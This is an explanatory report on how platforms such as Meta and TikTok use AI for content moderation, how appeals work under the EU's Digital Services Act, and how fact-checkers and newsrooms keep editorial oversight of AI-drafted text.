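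The 50% refers to requests for human review, a much smaller category than all moderation decisions, since software already made most of those. But it includes many of the doubtful cases that software used to pass to people. User appeals still generally went to human moderators.

The Financial Times' sources gave cost as the main motive, with savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denies this and cites quality instead. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work and had now told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The article also reports that Meta had trained its systems partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. This will cause a problem later, because a company with few reviewers will have few new human decisions to train on.

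### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta's main evidence is that language models make 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers when they enforce against violating content, and find 10% more violations. A system can easily reduce wrongful removals by removing less, but then it will miss more violations. If Meta's figures are right, the models do better on both counts, which means they are better at telling posts that break the rules from posts that don't.

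However, Meta ran the tests itself and no outsider has checked them. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that accounts of the tests don't explain how Meta conducted them, what counted as a mistake or which languages they covered. Meta gave the same two percentages in June and in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests". It was replacing Gemini between those months, so the figures may describe a model it no longer uses.

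An average can also improve while some users are much worse off. In this invented example, the AI system makes exactly 13% fewer mistakes than people:

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 900 | 90 | 63 |
| Less common languages | 100 | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 87 |

People who post in less common languages could now be suffering more than twice as many mistakes. Meta has published nothing that confirms this or rules it out, but Du and colleagues found models considerably less accurate in Tamil and Swahili than in English. The same could happen with satire or news footage, which are a small share of posts.

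Meta's March results are consistent with this. Its system for detecting adult sexual solicitation made over 60% fewer mistakes than the review teams and caught twice as many violations. Other successes involved fake login pages and celebrity impersonation. If the tests are comparable and the average improvement is 13%, some other areas must have improved by less than 13% or got worse. Meta hasn't published results for political speech or satire.

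The total number of mistakes depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate. AI review is cheap, so a platform may review more posts than before. With 13% fewer mistakes per decision, a 15% increase in decisions brings the total back to about where it started.

### One in a thousand, or one in ten

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users produced on Facebook and Instagram in the last quarter of 2025. Meta counts that content in the hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of every 100 billion is 100 million. The real number may be a good deal lower, since "less than 0.1%" is an upper limit.

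Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative for anyone whose post was removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. This is compatible with the 0.1% figure, which is a share of all content, because Meta removes less than 1% of all content.

Both reports cover 2025, before the March announcement, so they are at best a baseline for judging the new systems, and not a very steady one. In the last quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Adult nudity on Instagram also appeared to rise because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta now plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content it misses. If the measuring system misses the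 same kinds of content as the moderating system, the reported numbers could improve without the platform getting any better.

### What Meta's employees say

On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who described a much less orderly change. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes one who had tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed: "It's been really a mess." Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* reports that some teams had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff, but Dupré reports that they kept half or two-thirds. The cuts affected contractors and full-time employees who handled complicated cases.

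The employees said that the AI systems misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and often removed legitimate posts. They also said that affected users found it much harder to reach anyone who could help. Staff had made similar complaints to the Financial Times in June, when one said the models were still removing or hiding harmless content.

These people are well placed to know whether a team still exists, but less able to judge whether the overall error rate has gone up, since the failures that reach them are the complicated ones. They were also anonymous, and some may have had colleagues replaced by the system they were criticising. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the moderation systems are opaque even to staff, because thousands of changing factors affect how they classify and rank a post.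 Some employees suspected political influence on the algorithms but could not verify it. Meta called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy "baseless".

The outside evidence also has problems. According to Infobae, Repro Uncensored, an organisation that documents online censorship, recorded 657 incidents across all platforms in the first half of 2026, 514 of them on Meta's. Several news reports compare the 657 with the 210 recorded on Meta's platforms in the whole of 2025. The comparison should use the 514, which were recorded at nearly five times the 2025 rate.

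That is still a steep rise, but it doesn't show that AI caused it. Repro Uncensored and the Guardian earlier reported 81 incidents for 2024 and 210 for 2025, so the count was already growing quickly before the March announcement. Publicity may have led more people to report their cases. The count includes severe restrictions as well as removals, and some incidents may not have been mistakes. Meta also says most of the accounts it removed in Brazil around the presidential election fell under court orders or electoral rules, and a court order could have the same effect whether a person or a program carried it out.

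Neither side's evidence shows whether moderation has become more accurate. Meta could do the most to settle this by publishing error rates for each language and type of content and having an outside group check a random sample of the decisions. In March, Aswad and colleagues asked Meta to share its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

TikTok also put several hundred British moderation jobs at risk in August 2025, planning to rely more on AI and move some of the work to other European offices and outside contractors. Meta, by contrast, started its cuts with contractors. TikTok said automated systems took down about 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. That figure measures the share of removals that are automated, so it would rise even if the systems wrongly removed more harmless videos. The Communication Workers Union objected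 that the AI was immature, and Meta's employees raised a similar objection a year later.

### Harm to the people who review

The harm to moderators is also a good reason to want fewer people doing this work. They spend their days looking at killings, torture and the abuse of children. Former moderators for Meta's contractors in Kenya have described post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other serious mental health problems after work that paid as little as $1.50 an hour, according to Știrile ProTV. In December 2024, medical reports filed in a lawsuit there showed that more than 140 of them had been diagnosed with PTSD. They had joined the lawsuit and volunteered for assessment, so their diagnoses can't give a rate for moderators in general. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a similar case brought by American moderators.

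Aswad and colleagues say one possible benefit of Meta's plan is sparing reviewers from the most harmful material. This benefit is probably greatest for images of child abuse, where automatic removal is also easiest to defend.

Whether AI makes the job easier for the remaining reviewers depends partly on how many the platform keeps. Suppose ten people each watch 100 violent videos a day, and AI takes over 90% of the videos. If the platform keeps all ten people, each watches ten videos a day. If it keeps one, the other nine no longer watch any, but the remaining reviewer still watches 100, probably the ambiguous ones that need the closest attention.

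A platform can also make viewing less harmful. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, found that reviewers at Google were in a better mood when they saw violent and extremist images in greyscale instead of colour. Software could also blur a video until the reviewer chooses to look, or describe it in words first. A written description would spare the reviewer some distress, but the reviewer would then read the machine's interpretation before seeing the evidence, which can lead to automation bias.

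## Appeals against automated and human decisions

When somebody appeals, a platform has to reconsider its decision, and this is often the first time a person looks at the post. In the first half of 2026, TikTok took down about 104 million uploads in the European Union, and software removed 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

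### An appeal about a missing bridge

Suppose that during the flood, somebody posts that residents should escape over the old bridge, although the river has already carried it away. The platform removes the post as dangerous and adds its picture to a match list. A resident then shares a screenshot of the post with the caption "Don't do this, the bridge has gone", and the matching software removes that too. Her appeal could go through six steps:

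1. The platform tells her what it removed, which rule it applied and whether software made the decision.
2. She files a complaint, explaining that she was warning people.
3. A second reviewer looks at the case. Somebody who sees only the screenshot will probably repeat the mistake, so the reviewer also needs her caption and her explanation.
4. If the platform upholds the removal, she can ask an outside body to review it.
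5. If she wins, the platform restores the post and cancels any penalty on her account. It can't restore the audience she would have had that night.
6. The platform works out what caused the mistake, fixes it and restores other posts that it removed for the same reason.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Here the match list is correct because the original post was dangerous, and deleting the entry would let new copies through. The platform should keep the entry and send matches with a new caption to a reviewer. With the Colombian police cartoon, the entry itself was the mistake. In other cases a classifier may need new training examples, or the rule may need an exception for people who repeat a dangerous claim to warn others. Reviewers therefore need to record why they reversed a decision, because engineers can't work out what to fix from a count of successful appeals.

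### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turns most of these steps into legal duties. The final text from the Council of the European Union begins with the notice. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' material must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts something as illegal or contrary to its terms. Restrictions include removing or demoting a post, stopping payments and suspending an account. The statement must cover:

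- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision, and whether the service acted on a report or on its own initiative
- any use of automated means to find the post or make the decision
- the law or contractual term that the service relied on, and why the post falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The duty doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, which mostly means spam, or when the service has no contact details for the user.

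Article 20 covers complaints to the platform itself. Users and people whose reports the platform rejected have at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must give a reasoned decision and, if the complaint provides sufficient grounds, promptly reverse its original one. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". This rule applies only to complaints, so software can still make the first decision alone.

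Article 21 lets users take a dispute to any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. The text doesn't require them to complain to the platform first, and they can go to court at any stage. The body charges users nothing or a nominal fee, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement.

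Article 15 requires reports at least once a year on complaints, the time taken to decide them and the number of reversals. Platforms that use automated moderation must also publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". These indicators measure error more directly than the reversal rate, which Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. The standard reporting template has a table for accuracy, precision and recall by service and language, according to Maynard's guide to the data. Article 15 has no equivalent requirement for human reviewers, so the reports needn't reveal whether people or software make fewer mistakes.

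Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21. For large platforms, the appeal rights in these articles mostly apply to decisions that enforce the platforms' own terms. Such decisions made up 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

The Commission also enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. It has made a preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions don't comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. This finding doesn't settle whether Meta breached the DSA. Failure to comply can lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice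 and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

### When a reviewer has seconds per case

Article 20(6) doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. A reviewer might investigate a complaint for an hour or click "agree" on the software's recommendation after three seconds.

TikTok's moderators may have little time for each complaint. Judging by Drecksler's figures, TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU in the second half of 2025, and Maynard's table lists about 15.4 million complaints. If the moderators worked 35 hours a week and spent a tenth of their time on complaints, they would have about 78 seconds for each one. The tenth is a guess, but a fifth would still allow about two and a half minutes.

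The average time per case is a poor test of human involvement. In 78 seconds, a reviewer can easily see that software wrongly removed a photograph of a birthday cake as nudity, but can't watch a five-minute video, let alone find out what a dialect word in it means. Better tests are whether the reviewer opened the post, understood the language, read the complaint and had the authority to reverse the decision. Because of automation bias, it also matters whether the reviewer formed a view before seeing the software's decision.

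A platform could test whether reviewers exercise their own judgement by mixing old cases whose correct outcome it already knows into their queue. If it included 100 wrongful removals, each with a confident recommendation to uphold, reversing 90 would show that reviewers were exercising judgement, while reversing only five would show that their involvement was nominal, however long they spent on each case.

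Reviewing every complaint thoroughly would be expensive. At ten minutes each, TikTok's complaints would occupy about 2,800 full-time moderators, or three-quarters of its EU total. It makes sense to handle easy complaints quickly and spend the time saved on harder ones, provided somebody checks a sample of the quick decisions.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

The European Commission counts 165 million internal appeals since the DSA began to apply, and platforms reversed their decision in 30% of them. That is almost 50 million reversals. Maynard's total for the second half of 2025 is 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome, of which very large platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1%. The difference isn't good evidence of a rise, since Maynard covers only the largest services and only those that disclosed outcomes. Rates also vary widely between services:

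| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.51 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.43 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% |

Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without saying how any of them ended.

The shops' high reversal rates may partly reflect sellers fixing the problems that got their listings removed. If a seller adds a missing safety certificate and the shop restores the listing, the report counts this as a reversal, even though the original removal was correct.

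### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Because people choose whether to appeal, those who do are unlikely to be typical of everyone whose posts are removed. In an invented example, a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5% of them wrongly. Of the people whose posts were wrongly removed, 20% appeal, compared with 2% of those whose posts were correctly removed. If the reviewers who hear the appeals never make a mistake, about 34% of appeals succeed, even though only 5% of removals were wrong.

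| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| Reversals | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Removals without an appeal | 4,000 | 93,100 | 97,100 |

The platform reverses about 34% of appealed removals, although only 5% of all its removals were wrong. Its review of appeals makes no errors, but 4,000 wrong removals remain in place because nobody appealed them.

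Platforms with very different error rates can also have the same reversal rate, and the reverse is true as well:

| Removals that are wrong | Wrongly removed users who appeal | Rightly removed users who appeal | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 34% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 34% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

YouTube might resemble the last row. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily suspend the processing of complaints from people who frequently make manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard found that YouTube had imposed 1,516,915 such suspensions in six months. If many of the complaints it receives are unfounded, its reversal rate will be low whatever the quality of its original decisions. But YouTube may also be slow to admit mistakes. If the reviewers in the first example missed half of the wrongful removals, the reversal rate would fall to 17%, so worse appeal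 reviews would make the platform look better.

The suspensions can also be unfair, because a user whose first ten complaints were unfounded may have a valid eleventh. Article 23 requires a platform to assess each suspension individually, but YouTube imposed more than 8,000 a day.

TikTok's reported accuracy is hard to reconcile with the number of decisions it reversed. Social Media Today reports TikTok's claim that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* puts total removals at about 112 million, 93.8% of them automated. Together, these figures imply about 2.5 million automated mistakes, but TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The two numbers needn't match, because complaints can also be about suspended accounts, reduced visibility or rejected reports.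 The 97.6% is also difficult to interpret without knowing how TikTok confirmed the decisions. A platform that treated every unappealed removal as correct would miss the 4,000 mistakes in the example.

Dividing reversals by removals is more informative. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives worldwide totals of about 175.3 million removed videos and 8.4 million reinstated ones, or 4.8%. If the reinstatements were correct, this is roughly a minimum for the share of wrongful removals, since it leaves out mistakes that nobody contested. It is only a rough minimum because some reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter. Estimating the full error rate still requires a random sample of all removals.

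### Out-of-court bodies

Very few disputes go to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes in that period, and 85.5% went against the platform. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, the bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

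The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Dublin-based centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received over 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of which were eligible. It issued 10,285 decisions, each taking 65 days on average.

In 72% of those decisions, it never saw the disputed material. The centre asks the platform for the content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default. For posts that a platform left up, it can also use the link that the user supplied. The results separate into cases that it examined and cases that it didn't:

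| Type of decision | Number | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts, after review | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up, after review | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts, after review | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Default decisions | 7,378 | All, without review |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed. Including default decisions would raise this to 88%. If the 85.5% in Maynard's table also includes default decisions, it may mostly measure how often platforms failed to send the evidence.

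This affects account suspensions most. They made up 44% of eligible disputes, but platforms rarely supplied the post that led to the suspension. Some said they couldn't find it, and some sent only the user's profile text. With a default decision, these users formally win, but no one has considered their case.

Selection also affects the outside bodies' results. Three civil society organisations submitted over 1,000 of the disputes in which the centre reviewed posts left online, nearly half of the total, and the centre overturned the platform in 68% of those they submitted. Organisations that look for hate speech choose posts that seem to break the rules, so this rate is a poor measure of how platforms handle an average report. It is still good evidence that platforms leave up many posts that violate their own policies.

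The centre overturned only 31% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation (96 of 310), compared with 70% for hate speech. It also upheld all 12 removals for misinformation that it reviewed. The centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, which allow many false posts, so a post may be false even if the centre upholds the decision to leave it up.

One successful misinformation case concerned a TikTok video of a newsreader talking about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. Somebody had added an artificial voiceover and matched the presenter's lips to it. In March 2026 a media development organisation disputed TikTok's decision to leave the video up, and the centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content. It was still online in mid-April.

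Platforms often ignore decisions they dislike. Of the 1,000 or more decisions on disputes from the three organisations, the centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Meta did restore a Czech photographer's artistic nude in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute, and TikTok told the centre that it had carried out a decision in favour of a suspended Romanian user. Article 24 requires platforms to report the share of decisions they implement, but the centre says it still doesn't get consistent information on this.

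The centre's funding raises worries about bias both towards platforms and towards users. It started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) reported that fees charged to platforms for each case would fund it in future. A body that is paid per case and freely chosen by users has an incentive to please them. The DSA limits this incentive by capping fees at the body's costs and forbidding it to link members' pay to outcomes. The centre's record so far doesn't suggest that it automatically favours either side, since it upheld about two-thirds of the suspensions it could review.

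### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has a narrower scope but more power. Meta, then called Facebook, created it to review moderation decisions on its own platforms, and it began work in October 2020. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for it. The Board's authority comes from a corporate charter, so it cannot review decisions by TikTok or YouTube. Users and Meta can both submit cases, and the Board chooses which to hear. Five-member panels, including at least one member from the region concerned, decide by majority vote.

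Meta must obey the Board's rulings on particular posts, whereas Appeals Centre Europe can only recommend. The Board's policy recommendations aren't binding either. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of them, and it says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80%, or about 260. That count is generous, since Meta could explore an idea and then drop it.

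The Board has only 21 members, and Facebook and Instagram receive millions of complaints every six months in the EU alone, so it can't offer an ordinary user a realistic route of appeal. The Board's main effect has to come from changes that also help people whose cases it never hears. For example, Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company took the Board's advice and made its notices more specific when it restricts posts that governments report as illegal. Over a year, the rate at which Meta notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

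In the second half of 2025 the Board agreed to examine how Meta disables accounts. Turner calls this its first review of account-level enforcement, although in 2021 it had upheld Donald Trump's suspension and told Facebook to reconsider the indefinite length. The new review addresses a more common problem, in which a platform may disable an account because of many posts over several years. A reviewer then needs the account's history as well as its last post, and Appeals Centre Europe usually can't get even the last post. The Board can question Meta directly, but Meta decides what to tell it and, as the Colombian cartoon case showed, what the Board may publish.

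### Disputing a fact-check label or a Community Note

A person who objects to a fact-check label may think either that the fact-check is wrong or that it is about something other than her post. In Meta's programme, the fact-checking organisation that gave the rating considers the first kind of objection, because Meta doesn't change ratings. The user can supply new evidence, or correct her post and ask the organisation to update the rating.

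The second kind is a complaint about matching. For example, software might attach the notice to a copy of the old flood photograph that gives its true date. The fact-checker's article is accurate, so the platform needs to remove the notice from that copy and leave it on the others. If the fact-check is wrong, the platform has to remove the notice from every copy. A useful complaint form would have users specify which of the two mistakes they are reporting.

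It is less clear how the DSA applies. Article 17 requires a statement of reasons for restrictions, including demotion, and a rating of False reduces a post's reach. However, the article covers posts that a platform restricts as illegal or incompatible with its terms, and Meta treats false posts separately from posts that break its rules. A notice that only adds information is even harder to describe as a restriction.

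On X, a user whose post has a Community Note can request additional review, and X then asks more contributors to rate the note. The scoring algorithm recalculates the note's status from all the ratings. Nobody rules on the objection itself, so a user who can show that a note's source is fake has no editor to send the proof to. The user has to persuade enough raters with different viewpoints, or hope that a contributor writes a better note.

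The lack of an editor protects notes from powerful people who might demand a retraction. But the person affected gets no reasoned decision, and a note may disappear because its critics are well organised, as happened after the appeal to Telegram subscribers over the Kennedy note. A contributor whose correct note never gets enough ratings also has no recourse, since no reviewer can publish it anyway.

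### What AI systems can do in an appeal

AI systems can speed up appeals without deciding them. They can translate a complaint, summarise a long video, or place an appeal over a journalist's suspended account ahead of one over a holiday joke. They can also group similar cases. If 215 people appeal against removals of the same cartoon, one reviewer should see all the appeals together.

Each of these tasks can affect the result. A complaint that software puts at the bottom of the queue may wait until the answer no longer matters. A summary that leaves out the words "Don't do this" turns the resident's warning back into dangerous advice. Reviewers should therefore see the original post beside the summary, and the platform should regularly check some of the cases that its software ranks as unimportant.

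Letting a model decide the appeal is riskier, especially if it also made the first decision. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against wrongful removals. An independent reviewer who recognises 90% of such mistakes will reverse 900. The same model, given the same posts and instructions, will repeat most of its errors. It may reverse some borderline cases by chance, because language models can give different answers to the same question, and these reversals would make the appeal system appear to work.

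The objection is weaker when the appeal contains new information. A model that removed the resident's screenshot might restore it after reading her explanation. But people who spread dangerous advice would soon learn to claim they were only warning others, so someone has to check the explanation against the post. A different model with different training might catch some of the first one's errors, although similar systems often fail on the same items. In any case, Article 20(6) doesn't allow a second model to replace the human reviewer.

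Models can also draft the reasons that Article 17 requires, but a fluent explanation may not describe the actual decision. If a classifier gave a post a score of 0.93, a language model can write a plausible paragraph about why the post broke the rule without any information about what produced the score. The user might then use her appeal to answer a reason that had nothing to do with the removal. It would be better to tell her that software gave the post a high score under a particular rule, and have the reviewer write the reasons after examining the post.

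Past appeals can serve as training data because they record where people corrected the software's mistakes, and Meta has reportedly used them this way. But which mistakes get corrected depends on who appeals. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 harmless jokes in each of two languages. In the first language, 200 people appeal. In the second, only 20 do, because the appeal form is poorly translated. Reviewers restore all 220 posts. If the platform labels every other removal as correct, 80% of the harmless jokes in the first language will be labeled as violations in the training data, and 98% in the second. A model trained on this data will probably treat speakers of the second language worse, although the original mistakes were equally common in both.

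A removal without an appeal should count as unknown rather than correct. To estimate how many removals were wrong, the platform can have reviewers judge a random sample of them in each language from scratch, including posts whose authors never appealed.

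## Editorial oversight in newsrooms and fact-checking organisations

An editor decides what a newspaper or fact-checking organisation publishes in its own name and has to answer for it afterwards, whereas a reviewer who hears appeals considers one post at a time.

A fact-checker investigating a radio caller's claim that the council switched its flood pumps off to save money might have a pump log, an engineer's account and an email from a former employee. The editor has to decide how much proof the article needs and hold the next article to the same standard, even if the next claim comes from the council. She also has to think about the people involved. The engineer could lose his job, the caller is a private individual who might face abuse if the article named him, and the email has other people's addresses on it. If the log turns out to be from the wrong night, she has to correct the article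 and explain what went wrong.

### What the two codes require

Two networks have written duties like these into codes. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) accepts members worldwide and publishes its criteria in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) covers Europe, and more than 40 organisations helped to draft the EFCSN's *Code of Standards*. Both make members state publicly who exercises editorial control. They differ on some details:

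| | IFCN | EFCSN |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | More than one named source for each key element, unless only one is relevant | At least two for the central claim, unless only one is relevant |
| Anonymous sources | As much detail as the source's safety allows | Only if naming them is unsafe and other evidence supports them |
| Contact | Ask whoever made the claim for evidence, where possible | Offer named people a right of reply, where appropriate and possible |
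| Editing | No rule about a second person | At least one round by someone other than the author |
| Corrections | Correct openly and try to reach people who saw the original | Add a note to the article, explain substantial errors and keep a public record |

The editor still has to judge whether the exception covers the engineer, since losing a job may not count as a risk to his safety. Even if it does cover him, the article can't rely on his word alone under the European code, and the log probably can't show why the pump stopped.

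These duties apply however the draft was written, but AI makes one of them ambiguous. A fact-checker who has a language model write an article and then edits it himself could argue that the model is the author and he is the second person. It makes more sense to treat him as the author and have a colleague edit the article, because the rule is meant to ensure that someone who didn't make the original judgements reads it.

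To join the IFCN, an organisation pays a fee and an outside assessor judges it against 31 criteria. The assessors are journalism professors, researchers or media consultants, and the network's advisory board reviews their work. The EFCSN uses two assessors, who don't know each other's identity, and consults existing members from the same country or region. Its Governance Body, 11 people elected by the members, then decides by a two-thirds majority and can overrule the assessors. Full Fact's *International networks* describes a further review every two years.

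Assessors can check that a corrections policy exists much more easily than they can tell how carefully an editor read a particular draft. According to the European code, neither assessors nor the Governance Body can verify what members declare about their finances, so the network opens a sanctions procedure if a declaration turns out to be false.

### Corrections in practice

In *Beyond compliance*, Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026) examined the websites of 62 EFCSN members. All but one had a corrections policy, though 19 published no corrections between January 2024 and mid-October 2025. The others published 490 in total. In a random sample of 299 corrections, 19% changed a verdict or the method behind it, and most of the rest were minor updates or fixed typing errors. About two-thirds of the sample didn't state who was responsible for the mistake, and 37.5% gave no cause.

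An organisation that publishes no corrections may have made no mistakes, missed them or kept quiet about them. The more articles it publishes, the less likely it is to have made no mistakes. Suppose 1% of fact-checks need correcting. An organisation that published four a month, the minimum for EFCSN applicants, would have about a 42% chance of needing no corrections over that period. For one that published 500 articles, the chance would be under 1%. An empty corrections page is therefore more suspicious at a large organisation than at a small one.

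Brautović and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much an organisation published and its rate of corrections. They suggest that newsroom culture, resources and openness explain the differences. If so, an organisation with many corrections may simply be more honest about its mistakes than others. They sorted the causes of corrections into types such as factual and technical, with no separate type for AI, so the study can't show whether AI tools have led to more mistakes.

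### Newsrooms' own AI rules

Fengler (2026), in *Fact-Checking*, describes a study that compared what fact-checkers said in interviews with the written AI guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations, and found that the two largely agreed. The guidelines emphasised human oversight, accountability and openness about the use of AI, and often banned producing content automatically. Fact-checkers also found a detector result such as "60–70% AI-generated" hard to explain to the public. An editor has to decide whether to print such a number, describe it in words or leave it out until there is better evidence.

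Organisations' rules vary most on who may write the first draft. In 2023 the news agency Reuters told its staff that reporters and editors would be fully involved in approving any content that relied on AI, and responsible for it, which allowed AI drafts if journalists approved them. The Associated Press, another agency, was stricter. In August 2023 it told staff not to use generative AI to create publishable content and to treat its output as unvetted source material. As of early 2025, Full Fact reserved the verdict for its staff.

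Reuters, the Associated Press and Full Fact also took different approaches to disclosure. Reuters promised "robust disclosures" about its use of AI tools. The Associated Press required a clear label when an AI-generated image was itself the subject of a story. Full Fact publishes descriptions of how its tools work, which help readers judge the tools but include little about how staff produced a particular article. The two news agencies set their rules in 2023 and may have relaxed them since.

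### From an alert to a published check

Full Fact's accounts of its work, together with the European code, suggest this route for the pump claim:

1. The software finds the claim in the radio phone-in and sends an alert. No person is involved yet.
2. A fact-checker reads the alert. He can drop the claim if the transcript is wrong or the subject doesn't matter enough.
3. He traces the claim and looks for evidence on both sides. He can stop if the council withholds the log and he has no other good source.
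4. He offers the council a chance to reply. A convincing answer may change the verdict or end the check.
5. An editor who didn't write the article reads it alongside the evidence. She can send it back, remove a name or refuse to publish it.
6. The organisation publishes the article. If a reader points out a mistake, the editor can correct or withdraw it.

People can stop the process at every step after the first, but they can't review a claim that the software missed, because they get no alert about it. A new tool can also bypass the editor. If software shortens an approved article for social media, it might turn "one pump stopped for 40 minutes" into "the pumps stopped", and nobody would check the change before readers saw it.

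### Two failures

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began publishing personal finance articles drafted by an AI tool. Connie Guglielmo, then its editor-in-chief, wrote in January 2023 that editors had outlined the articles before the tool drafted them, then expanded and edited the drafts. CNET nevertheless published an article saying that $10,000 in an account paying 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, instead of $300. It eventually corrected 41 of the 77 articles.

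These articles had editors, so another approval step might have made little difference. The review process lacked a step where someone worked out the figures independently. An editor can easily read a fluent explanation of compound interest without doing the calculation, particularly if they are prone to automation bias.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which didn't exist. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list and hadn't checked it. The newspaper had bought the supplement from King Features, a syndication company. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the newspaper's owner, acknowledged that the editorial team hadn't reviewed the supplement before it was printed.

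In this case a more basic check was missing, because no editor at the newspaper had read the list. Looking up the 15 titles would have taken a few minutes. When material passes through several organisations, each can easily assume that another has checked it, so the newspaper that publishes it needs to find out whether anyone has.

### Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act

European law now gives publishers a reason to be able to prove that an editor did the work. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, covers text that an AI system generates or manipulates and that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever uses the system has to disclose this. Apart from an exemption for law enforcement, the duty falls away only if both of these conditions hold:

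- The text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control".
- A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). A recent amendment to the Act gives providers of some existing AI systems until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it doesn't delay the duty on publishers. Publishers must also label text they generated before August 2 if it appears on or after that date and nobody has reviewed it.

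Under the European Commission's guidelines, people with relevant knowledge should examine the substance of the text deliberately, and at a minimum check its accuracy. Editorial control means that an editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority. Grammar corrections, automated checks, a written policy or a cursory approval are not enough. CNET's editors might have struggled to meet this standard if they had only improved the prose.

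One of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The newspaper must label the summary unless somebody reviews it, even if a journalist wrote the original article. The exception no longer applies if software substantively changes a text after the editor approves it. The tool's shortened version of the pump article would therefore need either a label or another review by the editor.

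Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The Commission says the responsible person, organisation or job title should be easy to find, along with contact details. A company can fill this role, so readers may never learn which editor approved an article. The European fact-checking code goes further and requires members to identify their editors.

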